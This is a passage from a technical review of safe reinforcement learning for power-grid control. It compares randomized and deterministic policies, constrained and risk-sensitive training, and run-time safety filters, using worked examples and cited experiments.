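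The argument applies better to costs that an operator can tolerate as long as the total stays moderate, such as equipment wear or emissions. Even then, a random draw may be unnecessary. If the decision recurs, a deterministic controller with a counter can take the risky action every fifth time and get the same long-run average as a randomized one. If the action is continuous, an intermediate amount may do even better. When each additional megawatt of redispatch brings less benefit and costs at least as much as the one before, always redispatching the average amount is at least as good as alternating between large and small amounts. Line switching has no intermediate option because a line is either open or closed.

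Removing a mixture's noise at deployment can push the expected cost over the limit. With a limit of 0.6, the best mixture in the example takes the risky action 60% of the time. If the designer keeps only the most probable action, the controller always takes the risky one and the expected cost rises to 1. Montenegro and colleagues avoid this in continuous control by analysing the deterministic policy that will be deployed. They show that, under certain assumptions, training with noise can lead to the best deterministic policy that respects the limits.

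### Training for entropy and robustness

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, such as SAC, adds an entropy bonus to the reward at every step. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$, or temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Because the learner also receives the bonus at later steps, it favours states from which it will be able to act randomly.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that such training protects against certain changes in the reward and in the behaviour of the system. One of their examples has a single decision with rewards of 2 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time, and its reward plus entropy is 2.31. The theory implies that this policy earns at least 2.31 on average for every pair of new rewards $\tilde r_1,\tilde r_2$ that satisfies

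$$e^{2-\tilde r_1}+e^{1-\tilde r_2}\le1 .$$

A policy that always takes the first action is guaranteed a reward of only 2, because the condition allows $\tilde r_1$ to be barely above 2 if $\tilde r_2$ is very high. Every reward that satisfies the condition is higher than the one used in training. The guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about which action is better, but not the case where both are worse than expected. To cover that case, the designer has to train on a deliberately pessimistic reward.

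The result for changes in the system also needs a pessimistic reward. If $r$ is the true reward, which must be positive, and a run has $T$ steps, the learner should train on

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H\big[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The logarithm gives low rewards more weight. The second term measures how unpredictable the next state is, so computing it requires some knowledge of the system unless that term is the same everywhere. Training on $\bar r$ then maximizes a lower bound on the return under the worst change in a certain set. For discrete actions, the set's size is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy. This size limits the total change, which may consist of a few large changes or many small ones.

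The set excludes some changes that matter for a power grid. It is defined by how much less likely a change makes the transitions seen in training, so it leaves out any change that makes a usual transition impossible. The permanent loss of a line can do this, because the same dispatch then produces different flows. The theorem also concerns expected return, so it does not limit how often blackouts occur. Eysenbach and Levine add that the protection is appreciable only with a fairly large entropy coefficient, and that their set differs from those used in conventional robust control.

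In one experiment, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Policies from standard and maximum-entropy training both succeeded almost every time for small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and for larger shifts both failed. In another task, the robot had to push a puck past an obstacle that was not there during training. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy varied its route and often got past.

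In a navigation task with forbidden areas, a maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside those areas and more random in open space. Both this policy and a standard policy with the same Gaussian noise added everywhere could get around a new obstacle, but the standard policy could do so only by entering the forbidden areas.

### Whether the benefit survives without the noise

The puck experiment suggests that switching off the randomness would remove part of the benefit. The policy got past the obstacle because it sometimes sampled a route that was still open. Without sampling, it would always take the same route and could fail every time if that route were blocked. Even with sampling, it gets past the obstacle often but not always, which may be good enough for a robot that can try again but not for a power grid.

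Entropy training can also change the most probable action, and that change remains when the noise is turned off. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study controllers that must never enter a set of failure states. If a state has $n$ actions after which the controller can still avoid failure forever, a safe policy's entropy there is at most $\ln n$. This maximum is 1.61 for five such actions and zero for one. Because training rewards entropy, the learner tends to avoid states with few safe actions.

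In Massiani and colleagues' example of a grid world beside a cliff, a higher temperature moves the most probable path further from the edge. This path takes longer but is more robust to errors in carrying out actions. The noisy training in the earlier redispatch example similarly left the deployed controller with a margin above 40 MW. Massiani and colleagues show the robustness in experiments but do not prove it. They do prove that a large enough penalty for failure gives the same most probable actions as forbidding failure, so standard algorithms can learn such a policy.

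Too much entropy can make a controller less robust. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained ten PPO controllers at each of five entropy settings on chaotic systems and measured how much sensor noise worsened their performance. Raising the entropy bonus made the controllers more robust up to a point, but in one system, raising it further made them less robust.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the bonus can even lead a controller into states from which it cannot recover. In their example, actions lie between −1 and 1, and the first one leads to either a good or a bad state. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. For a continuous action spread evenly over an interval, the entropy is the logarithm of the interval's width. With $\alpha=1$ and ignoring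 the slight discount, the two states are worth about

$$1+\ln0.2=-0.61\qquad\text{and}\qquad -1+\ln2=-0.31 .$$

SAC learned to go to the bad state because it can act completely at random there, while PPO learned to go to the good one. Switching off SAC's noise would not fix this, because the mean of its policy also leads to the bad state. The same paper reports that SAC learned to fly a simulated quadcopter along a path under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where PPO succeeded.

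Reducing the bonus by setting $\alpha$ below about 0.87, or raising the penalty in the bad state above about 1.3, would make the good state the better one in this example. A grid controller could face the same problem once a blackout has become unavoidable but has not yet happened. Every action is then equally useless, so the learner can collect the full entropy bonus until the run ends. The designer has to make the penalty for a blackout large enough to outweigh that bonus.

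## Constraints and risk measures in training

A controller that occasionally blacks out the grid can have a higher expected return than one that never does, whether or not its policy is random. This suggests that what the learner optimizes matters more than whether its policy is random. Designers who take this view add constraints to the training problem or give the worst outcomes extra weight.

The simplest change is to add a fixed penalty for breaking a limit. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that the size of the penalty is hard to choose, because the learner may ignore the limit if the penalty is small and may become too cautious to explore if it is large. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) observed this excessive caution in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, where a simulated car had to turn left across traffic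 and merge onto a highway. When they raised the collision penalty from 50 points to values such as 1,000, the car often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

In a CMDP the designer sets a limit on expected cost, and training finds the penalty. Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the policy's expected return, $J_C(\theta)$ its expected cost and $b$ the limit. The *Lagrangian*

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta)-b\big)$$

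charges a price $\lambda\ge0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit of cost above the limit. Training alternates between two updates with step sizes $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta\big(J_R(\theta)-\lambda J_C(\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(J_C(\theta)-b)\big).$$

Lagrangian methods update both the policy and a multiplier $\lambda$. The policy update is an ordinary policy-gradient step on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The multiplier update raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit. Su and colleagues call this the most commonly used approach to safe learning in power systems, partly because it combines easily with PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

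In the earlier example, the learner chooses between a risky action (reward 10, cost 1) and a safe one (reward 4, no cost), with a limit of 0.2 on expected cost. If it starts with $\lambda=0$, uses $\eta_\lambda=0.1$, and always takes the action with the higher reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, it takes the risky action until $\lambda$ reaches 6. Each update raises $\lambda$ by $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, so for about the first 75 updates the policy incurs five times the permitted cost. It then switches to the safe action, $\lambda$ falls by 0.02 per update, and after about four updates the risky action is better again. From then on the learner takes the risky action in one update out of five.

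The average cost over this cycle is exactly 0.2, but every policy in it is either too risky or safer than necessary. An engineer who stops training at a random point in the cycle has a one-in-five chance of deploying the policy that always takes the risky action. A larger step size would shorten the first phase but make the Lagrange multiplier oscillate more widely around 6.

Neural-network policies change more gradually but have the same weaknesses. Su and colleagues note that early policies may lie outside the safe region, later ones may oscillate near the limit, and the method does not guarantee strict compliance. In a simulator, early violations only waste computing time, but on a live grid they would be real. Some alternatives correct the policy directly. For example, projection-based constrained policy optimization takes a step that improves the return, then moves the policy back into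 the set of policies that meet the limit. This requires an accurate estimate of that set's boundary.

### C-PG

Montenegro and colleagues designed their constrained method, C-PG, to give a guarantee for the last policy in training, since that is the one an engineer would deploy. C-PG adds a term to the Lagrangian that discourages large multipliers:

$$\mathcal L_\omega(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\theta)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{C,i}(\theta)-b_i\big)+\frac{\omega}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2 .$$

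The policy is trained to maximize the regularized Lagrangian, and the multipliers are trained to minimize it. C-PG updates the policy first, then changes each multiplier $\lambda_i$ in proportion to $J_{C,i}-b_i-\omega\lambda_i$, where $J_{C,i}$ is the new policy's cost and $b_i$ is the limit on that cost. The $\omega\lambda_i$ term pulls the multiplier towards zero, which damps the oscillation between the policy and multiplier updates.

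The damping introduces an error. For a given policy, the best multiplier is the excess cost divided by $\omega$, so it stays above zero only if the policy slightly exceeds the limit. In the example, a multiplier of 6 requires an excess of 0.0006 with $\omega=10^{-4}$, but 0.06, or 30% of the limit, with $\omega=0.01$. Montenegro and colleagues observed a larger bias with $\omega=0.01$ than with smaller values on a linear control problem. Training with a slightly stricter limit compensates for this bias.

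The last policy provably comes close to the best return and to meeting every limit, however large the state space is. In the hardest case the proof covers, halving the error takes about 64 times as many runs, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The proof requires a *saddle point*, which is a policy and a set of penalty weights on the limits, each optimal given the other. It also assumes that the gradient at fixed weights becomes small only near the best policy (up to an error term), that the return and the constrained quantities change smoothly with the parameters, and that the gradient estimates have bounded variance.

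C-PG also bounds the loss from removing the noise after training. The loss grows with the noise $\sigma$, as it did without limits, but now also with the size of the multipliers, because a larger multiplier gives more weight to any change in cost. If $\sigma$ and $\omega$ shrink together, halving the error now takes about 256 times as many runs. However, the multipliers' ceiling is proportional to $1/\omega$, so the bound on the loss contains the ratio $\sigma/\omega$, which then stays constant. To make the bound vanish, $\sigma$ would have to shrink with the square of the error, and each halving would take about 1,000 times as many runs. If the multipliers stay well below their ceiling, the actual loss is much smaller than the bound.

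The experiments, with five repetitions each, went better than these bounds suggest. On a grid world with walls, C-PG solved the task with fewer runs than two earlier Lagrangian methods, and removing the randomness changed little. On a linear control problem with a cost on the actions, removing action noise lowered the cost enough for the deterministic policies to meet the limit consistently. This drop is expected if the cost curves upwards. For example, if the cost is the square of the action, zero-mean noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the average cost.

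Montenegro and colleagues also trained the simulated robots Swimmer and Hopper under a limit on energy use, with noise variances from 0.01 to 1. The more noise they used, the more energy use changed when they removed it, and an intermediate amount produced the best deterministic policy within the limit. Energy use rises smoothly with the action, but a cost that jumps at a threshold can rise sharply when the noise is removed, as it did for the turbine with a forbidden range. They did not test such a cost on the robots.

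*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* avoids the noise by keeping the policy deterministic during training and relying on randomness in the system for exploration. According to Montenegro and colleagues, its model-free version needs a number of runs that grows as the inverse error to the 18th power, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many runs.

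### Deterministic optima and problems that need randomness

The guarantee of reaching the best deterministic policy relies on a saddle-point assumption, which excludes CMDPs that need a randomized policy. In the choice between the risky and the safe action, the best deterministic policy within the limit earns 4. For any Lagrange multiplier, however, one of the two actions gives a Lagrangian of at least 5.2, the reward of the 20:80 mixture. Because of this gap, no deterministic policy forms a saddle point with any multiplier, and the theorem does not apply. The mixture forms a saddle point with a multiplier of 6.

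Where a deterministic saddle point exists, restricting the learner to deterministic policies usually doesn't lower its expected return. With the Lagrange multipliers fixed, the problem is an ordinary unconstrained one, so some deterministic policy is optimal if the controller sees the full state. If the network can represent that policy, no randomized policy that satisfies the constraints can achieve a higher expected return.

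Montenegro and colleagues assume that the deterministic saddle point exists without proving it. They cite a result that the duality gap is zero when the learner can choose among all stochastic policies and at least one of them stays strictly within the limits. Redispatch with diminishing benefits can satisfy the saddle-point assumption, but line switching often will not.

### What an average leaves out

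C-PG and the other Lagrangian methods above limit the expected cost, but the cost of a single run can differ greatly from it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a controller that can go left, which earns 1 and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends both. If expected damage may not exceed 5, the paper's optimal policy goes left with a probability of 5/6 at every step. One run in six ends with no damage, and about one in seven ends with more than twice the limit. If damage may not exceed 5 in any run, the controller goes left exactly five times and then right, which earns 5, the same as the first policy earns on average.

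*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) measures the bad runs directly. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose that a city loses no electricity supply on 90 of 100 evenings, 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) on six, 50 MWh on three and 500 MWh on one. The average loss is 7.1 MWh. The worst five evenings are those with losses of 500, 50, 50, 50 and 10 MWh, so the CVaR at 5% is

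$$\frac{500+50+50+50+10}{5}=132\ \text{MWh}.$$

At 1% it is 500 MWh, and at 100% it is the ordinary average.

Tang and colleagues built an early deep-learning method that optimizes CVaR. They extended DDPG with a critic that predicts both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the return. If the return is Gaussian, its CVaR is

$$\mu-s\,\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. The actor learns to raise this value and takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. The paper prints a different formula, $\mu-s\,\varphi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which subtracts at most 0.8 standard deviations, whereas the true CVaR at 1% subtracts 2.7. If the experiments used the printed formula, the settings were less cautious than their labels suggest.

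Tang and colleagues tested the car in faster and denser traffic than it had met in training, with 100 runs per condition. At $\alpha=0.02$ it completed every left turn without a collision, while PPO collided in 15 to 49% of runs. The car's caution was a drawback in merging, where at $\alpha=0.02$ it collided in at most 1% of runs but completed the merge in only 1 to 7%. Ordinary DDPG collided in 1 to 5% and merged in 95 to 99%. A car that never merged scored 0 and one that crashed lost 50, so waiting was a safe choice. Waiting may not be safe on a grid close to its limits, because doing nothing can end in a cascade.

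How the methods treat risk does not explain all the differences. At $\alpha=1$ the method should behave like DDPG, since both maximize the average return, but in the original traffic it collided in 15% of left turns and DDPG in none.

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) extends the same idea by training for a family of weighted averages over outcomes that includes CVaR. The worst-quarter score on which SAC beat TD3 in *RE-SAC* (2026) is in effect a CVaR at 25%, calculated across variations of the task.

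### Chance constraints and hard constraints

A *chance constraint* limits how often something bad may happen. In the version given by *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system must stay in a safe set $\mathcal C$ for the whole run with a probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(s_t\in\mathcal C\ \text{for all}\ t\le T\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

The frequency of violations does not depend on their size. In the example, the loss exceeded 20 MWh on 4% of the 100 evenings. If the loss on the worst evening had been 5,000 MWh, the share would still be 4%, but the CVaR at 5% would rise from 132 to 1,032 MWh.

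A learner can estimate the gradient of the probability that a run stays safe in the usual way, by scoring each run 1 if it stays safe and 0 otherwise. It can also limit the expected number of unsafe steps per run to $\delta$, which guarantees the chance constraint because the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that the two formulations are not equivalent. If a blackout lasts 60 five-minute steps, limiting unsafe steps to an average of 0.01 per run allows a blackout in only one run in 6,000, which is much stricter than the intended 1%. Su and colleagues report that learning methods based on chance constraints remain underexplored in power systems.

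Hard constraints permit no violations, however rare. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the total cost of a run must stay under its limit with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) pursues this by adding the remaining cost budget to the state, so that the policy can choose safer actions as the budget runs out, and describes the requirement as much stronger than a limit on average cost or CVaR. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also considers limits that must hold at every step, even during training. Su and colleagues say that most power-system limits are of this kind, although operators may let some voltages and line flows exceed their limits briefly. Training alone rarely guarantees that such a limit will hold, so designers add a safety filter.

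### One evening peak under each limit

Suppose the three-line grid carries 240 MW for a quarter of an hour every evening and the city's generators are already at full output. The controller can disconnect 40 MW of demand for that quarter of an hour, which makes the grid N-1 secure and leaves 10 MWh of demand unserved. The disconnection needs half an hour's notice, so the controller cannot wait for a line to fail before ordering it. If it leaves all demand connected, a line failure starts a cascade on one evening in 1,000, and the city loses 240 MW for five hours, or 1,200 MWh.

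| Limit on energy not supplied in an evening | Waiting | Disconnecting 40 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 2 MWh | 1.2 MWh: allowed | 10 MWh: forbidden |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 50 MWh | 24 MWh: allowed | 10 MWh: allowed |
| Mean of the worst 1% at most 50 MWh | 120 MWh: forbidden | 10 MWh: allowed |
| Above 20 MWh on at most 1% of evenings | 0.1%: allowed | 0%: allowed |
| Above 20 MWh on at most 0.01% of evenings | 0.1%: forbidden | 0%: allowed |
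| Never above 20 MWh | Forbidden | Allowed |

Under the average limit, the controller's policy is deterministic and it has to wait every evening, which gives a 31% chance of a blackout within a year. Tightening the limit does not help, because any average limit that allows disconnection also allows waiting. The designer could instead define cost as the square of the energy lost. Waiting would then have an average cost of 1,440 and disconnecting a cost of 100, so a limit of 500 would rule out waiting.

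CVaR and chance constraints rule out waiting only if their level is strict enough for an event as rare as a blackout. CVaR at 5% averages over the worst 5% of evenings, which here include 49 harmless evenings for every blackout. A chance constraint also depends on the period it covers, so a limit of 0.01% per evening still allows a 3.6% chance of a blackout per year. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the limit would have to be about one blackout in 36,000 evenings.

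The hard limit forbids waiting, but taken literally it may forbid every option, because the city loses power if two lines fail at once, even after 40 MW is disconnected. Operators therefore list the faults that the grid must survive, as in N-1 security, instead of requiring safety against every possible event. How well a hard limit protects the grid then depends on which faults are on the list.

Whether waiting is wrong depends on the operator's priorities. Waiting loses 438 MWh a year on average, while disconnecting demand every evening loses 3,650 MWh. An operator who still prefers disconnection considers one large blackout much worse than many small cuts of the same total size, and training can account for that preference only if the designer includes it in the objective or the limits.

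### Too few blackouts to learn from

A strict limit is useful in training only if the learner can detect when the policy exceeds it. Suppose the learner estimates cost from batches of 100 simulated evenings, the batch size in many of the C-PG experiments. If the controller always waits, about 90% of batches contain no blackout. The estimated cost in those batches is zero, so the multiplier falls even if the policy is over its limit. A batch with one blackout gives an estimate of 12 MWh per evening, ten times the true average, so the multiplier jumps.

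For a probability $p$ estimated from $n$ independent runs, the standard error relative to $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} .$$

Estimating the probability of a blackout with a relative error of 10% requires about 100,000 runs if that probability is 1 in 1,000, and 100 million if it is 1 in a million. CVaR also requires many runs because it uses only the worst fraction of them. With 100 runs, CVaR at the 1% level is estimated from a single run.

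Replacing samples with a fitted distribution can understate rare, large losses. The loss from waiting has a mean of 1.2 MWh and a standard deviation of about 38 MWh. A Gaussian with those values has a CVaR of 129 MWh at the 0.1% level, but the true CVaR is 1,200 MWh. Tang and colleagues suggest heavy-tailed or mixture distributions as future work, but these would still need data on the rare outcomes to fit the tail.

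*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more common in the simulator and giving each one less weight. If the designer raises the probability of the line failure from 0.1% to 10% and counts each resulting blackout as one hundredth of a blackout, 900 runs give the accuracy that previously took 100,000. The designer has to know which failures to provoke, and the simulator has to be able to produce them. A simulator that calculates only steady-state flows, for example, cannot produce a voltage collapse.

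## Checking each action before it is carried out

A safety filter works outside the policy. It predicts the effect of each action the policy proposes, then sends the equipment either that action or a safer one.

On one view, the policy's randomness matters little if the filter rejects every dangerous proposal. A controller that proposes opening line A once in 200 decisions would then be as safe as one that never proposes it. Malik (2026) makes this claim for power grids in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describing safety as "independent of policy quality or training distribution". Engineers would have to trust only the filter and would not need a formal proof about the neural network.

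### Masking forbidden actions

When the controller chooses among discrete actions, a mask can set the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the controller samples one. If a mask forbids all three line openings in the control-room example, the controller does nothing with probability 73.1% and redispatches with probability 26.9%. Learning can proceed as usual because the controller samples from the masked distribution.

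Rules about equipment are easy to enforce with a mask. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, use one to restrict their grid controller to actions that waiting times and maintenance permit. A mask against overloads would require predicting the result of every action, and one of their test grids has 66,978 actions. A filter applied after the policy samples an action has to check only that action.

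### Control barrier functions

For continuous actions, a common filter uses a *control barrier function*. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, describe the version for systems that move in steps. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The *safe set* is every state with $h(s)\ge0$, and $h(s)$ measures the remaining margin. Each action must satisfy

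$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. The controller may therefore use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of its margin in one step. A system that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves the set.

When a proposed action $a$ breaks the condition, the filter looks for the smallest correction $c$ that repairs it:

$$\min_{c,\ \varepsilon\ge0}\ |c|+K\varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t)-\varepsilon ,$$

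where $s_{t+1}$ is the predicted state after the action $a+c$, which must stay within the limits of the equipment. The term $\varepsilon$ allows a shortfall when no permitted action meets the condition. Its price $K$ is enormous, for example $10^{12}$, so the filter accepts a shortfall only when it has no choice.

The three lines to the city are N-1 secure up to 200 MW, so let $h=200-x$, where $x$ is their total flow in megawatts. Suppose the flow is 180 MW, demand will rise by 15 MW in the next five minutes, and $\eta=0.5$. The margin $h$ is 20 MW, and at least 10 MW must remain after the step. If the controller redispatches a further $a$ megawatts, the next flow is $195-a$, which must not exceed 190. The filter therefore raises any proposal below 5 MW to 5 MW and leaves larger ones unchanged.

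If the forecast could be 4 MW too low, a cautious filter allows for a rise of 19 MW, and the minimum becomes 9 MW. Cheng and colleagues allow for errors in their model in the same way. They estimate the errors from data during training and require the condition to hold even for the worst error in the estimated range. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, rather than with certainty.

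The city's generators might have only 3 MW of spare capacity. With the original forecast, the filter uses all of it, and the flow reaches 192 MW, 2 MW more than the condition allows but still within the safe set. Cheng and colleagues prove that if such shortfalls never exceed $\varepsilon$, the margin never falls below $-\varepsilon/\eta$. With shortfalls of up to 2 MW, the flow can rise to at most 204 MW.

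The filter was tested with a stochastic policy trained with TRPO and a deterministic one trained with DDPG. In the first task, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the mass and length in the filter's model were 40% too high. In the second, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, and the filter enforced a minimum distance of 2 metres. With the filter, neither learner left the safe region in either task. Without it, both learners went far outside the pendulum's safe region during training, and almost all car-following trials had collisions, even late in training.

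The filter kept the cars apart even though DDPG never learned to drive well. But even a good filter leaves little safety margin when the policy is poor. Early in training, the pendulum stayed near the edge of its safe region because the filter made only the smallest corrections needed for safety. By the end, the policies had learned to keep the pendulum well inside that region, and the filter no longer had to intervene.

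### What filtering does to policy-gradient learning

A filter that changes actions after the policy samples them can distort learning. If the policy proposes a redispatch from a Gaussian with a mean of 4 MW and a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the filter raises anything below 5 MW to 5 MW, then about 69% of proposals are carried out as exactly 5 MW. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that this happens generally when a filter moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Many proposals end up at the same point, so probability concentrates on the boundary of the safe set. The filtered actions then no longer have an ordinary probability density, but the policy gradient requires the gradient of the log density.

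When a filter corrects an action, the Gaussian policy's gradient factor, $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, should still use the action the policy proposed. Suppose the policy has a mean of 4 MW and a standard deviation of 2 MW, and the filter changes its proposal from 2 MW to 5 MW. The factor is $(2-4)/4=-0.5$ for the proposal but $(5-4)/4=0.25$ for the corrected action. If the result was good, using the corrected action raises the mean when the update should lower it.

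The error does not average out. If every redispatch earns a return of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the correct gradient estimate averages zero. The shortcut's estimate averages about 0.35, which pushes the mean upwards.

Gros and colleagues prove that a simple remedy makes the estimate correct on average:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{\text{prop}}\mid s)\,A(s,a_{\text{exec}})\big].$$

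The program has to record both the proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$ and the executed action $a_{\text{exec}}$, because the log-probability uses the proposed action, while the advantage $A$ measures how well the executed action did under the filtered policy.

A plain actor-critic learner applies this remedy automatically if it treats the filter as part of the grid. It then learns from the actions it proposed and the rewards that followed, much as if the grid itself had changed the actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that the updates are identical whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, provided the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only the value of states.

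Deterministic policies have a different problem, because the filter can stop them from learning. If the policy proposes 4 MW and the filter raises this to 5 MW, proposing 4.1 MW instead would make no difference. The gradient is therefore zero and the policy does not change, even if 7 MW would be better. A Gaussian policy with the same mean proposes more than 5 MW in 31% of cases and can learn from those. With several action components, a deterministic policy can still learn in directions along the boundary, but not across it. Gros and colleagues give the corrected gradient, which removes the part pointing across the boundary.

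A critic can be trained to estimate the value of unsafe proposals, but Markgraf and colleagues show that a perfect critic would give the same value to every proposal that the filter maps to the same action. In their quadrotor example, the deterministic policy trained with such a critic still proposed an action outside the safe set, and the filter did not replace it with the best safe one.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty, often proportional to the square of the correction, from the reward when the filter intervenes. In the example, a proposal of 4 MW then receives a larger penalty than one of 4.5 MW, which pushes the policy towards 5 MW. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which penalties that grew with the correction often worked better than constant penalties or none.

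For value-based learners such as DQN, Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value, rather than choosing from all actions and correcting an unsafe choice afterwards. The safe action closest to the policy's original choice may not be the best safe action.

### Random actions from a predictive controller

*Model predictive control* uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. In the robust version, the plan must stay within every limit for all disturbances in a given set. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* uses such a controller as the policy itself. Learning adjusts the controller's model, objective and constraints, but the plan must still satisfy every limit.

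The learner still needs random actions, and all of them must be safe. One option is to draw from a Gaussian until a draw is safe. Computing the gradient then requires knowing how the probability that a Gaussian draw is safe changes with the policy's parameters. Checking each draw also requires solving an optimization problem. Another option is to sample from a softmax over the planner's costs, with an infinite cost for unsafe actions. This usually requires solving many planning problems for each draw.

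The method that Gros and Zanon prefer adds the randomness to the planner's objective. If the planner minimizes a cost $\Phi$, the controller draws a random vector $d$ and minimizes

$$\Phi+d^{\top}u_0$$

instead, where $u_0$ is the first action of the plan. The constraints do not change, so every solution is safe, and each draw needs only one optimization.

Here too, probability concentrates on the boundary, because many values of $d$ lead to the same action at a limit. Gros and Zanon smooth the problem with a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows without bound as the action approaches a limit. A small parameter $\tau$ sets its strength. Different values of $d$ then give different actions slightly inside the limits, and the learner can compute the density and its gradient. Making $\tau$ smaller brings the policy closer to the solution of the original problem, but as $\tau$ approaches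 zero, probability again concentrates on the boundary.

How reliably this construction blocks unsafe actions depends on the planner's description of the disturbances. If engineers estimate the possible disturbances from a finite set of measurements, the probability of staying safe is below 1. A companion paper, also titled *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, covers deterministic policies, for which restricting exploration to safe actions causes its own technical difficulties.

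### A grid controller with a run-time shield

Malik's controller applies the idea to power grids. A policy trained with PPO proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line, and a shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If any line would exceed a loading threshold, the shield replaces the proposed action. The paper gives two versions of this rule. In the main text, the threshold is typically 100% and the replacement is the safe action that changes the fewest controls relative to the proposal. In the appendix, the threshold is 98% and the replacement is to do nothing.

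Malik also tested a two-level design. The policy chooses from a predefined set of abstract switching actions, and a lower level carries them out subject to the shield. The table gives results on a 14-substation grid, with runs of at most 200 steps. Peak loading is the highest loading on any line, averaged over 30 runs in normal operation and 20 runs with a forced line outage.

| Controller | Steps, normal | Peak, normal | Steps, outage | Peak, outage | Rejections per run, outage |
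|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 164.3 | 92% | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| PPO with shield | 187.6 | 89% | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% | – | – | – |
| Two-level policy with shield | – | – | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield clearly helped PPO, which survived about three times as long after an outage with it as without it. But the results do not support the claim that safety is independent of the policy, because with the shield in place, random actions lasted only about half of a normal run, while PPO lasted most of it. The appendix lists only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting a single line. Random actions may have failed sooner because disconnections that each pass the check can together leave too few lines to carry the load.

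The average peak of 114% also shows that the shield did not keep lines within the threshold. A shield can block actions that would cause overloads, but an outage can overload a line before the controller acts. If no available action relieves that overload, rejecting proposed actions does not help.

The two-level policy survived every outage run with one rejection in four runs, so most of its success came from proposals that needed no correction. The shield's contribution is unclear because Malik does not report how this policy performed after outages without it.

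On a larger grid that the policies had not seen in training, all four versions survived all 200 steps, including PPO alone. Peak loading was 88% for PPO alone, 91% for the shield-only version and 87% for the two-level policy with a shield. That test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents failures. Malik also does not state whether the policies sampled their actions in these tests or took the most probable one, so the experiments don't measure the effect of the policy's randomness.

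### Reweighting actions by predicted risk

Dogoulis and Cordy avoid simulating candidate actions during operation, a method common among competition agents. Their controller acts only when the most heavily loaded line reaches an activation threshold. The mask first removes actions that the rules forbid. A neural network, trained on simulated outcomes, then predicts the highest line loading $R(a)$ that would follow each remaining action, and the controller keeps the $K$ actions with the lowest predictions. Finally, it adjusts the policy's scores,

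$$\tilde h_a=h_a-\frac{\beta}{\tau}R(a),$$

and draws from a softmax over the $K$ candidates. Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the risk prediction, and a smaller $\tau$ makes differences in risk count for more.

They trained the policy with PPO and tested it on five unseen weeks for each of three grids. A full week has 2,017 steps.

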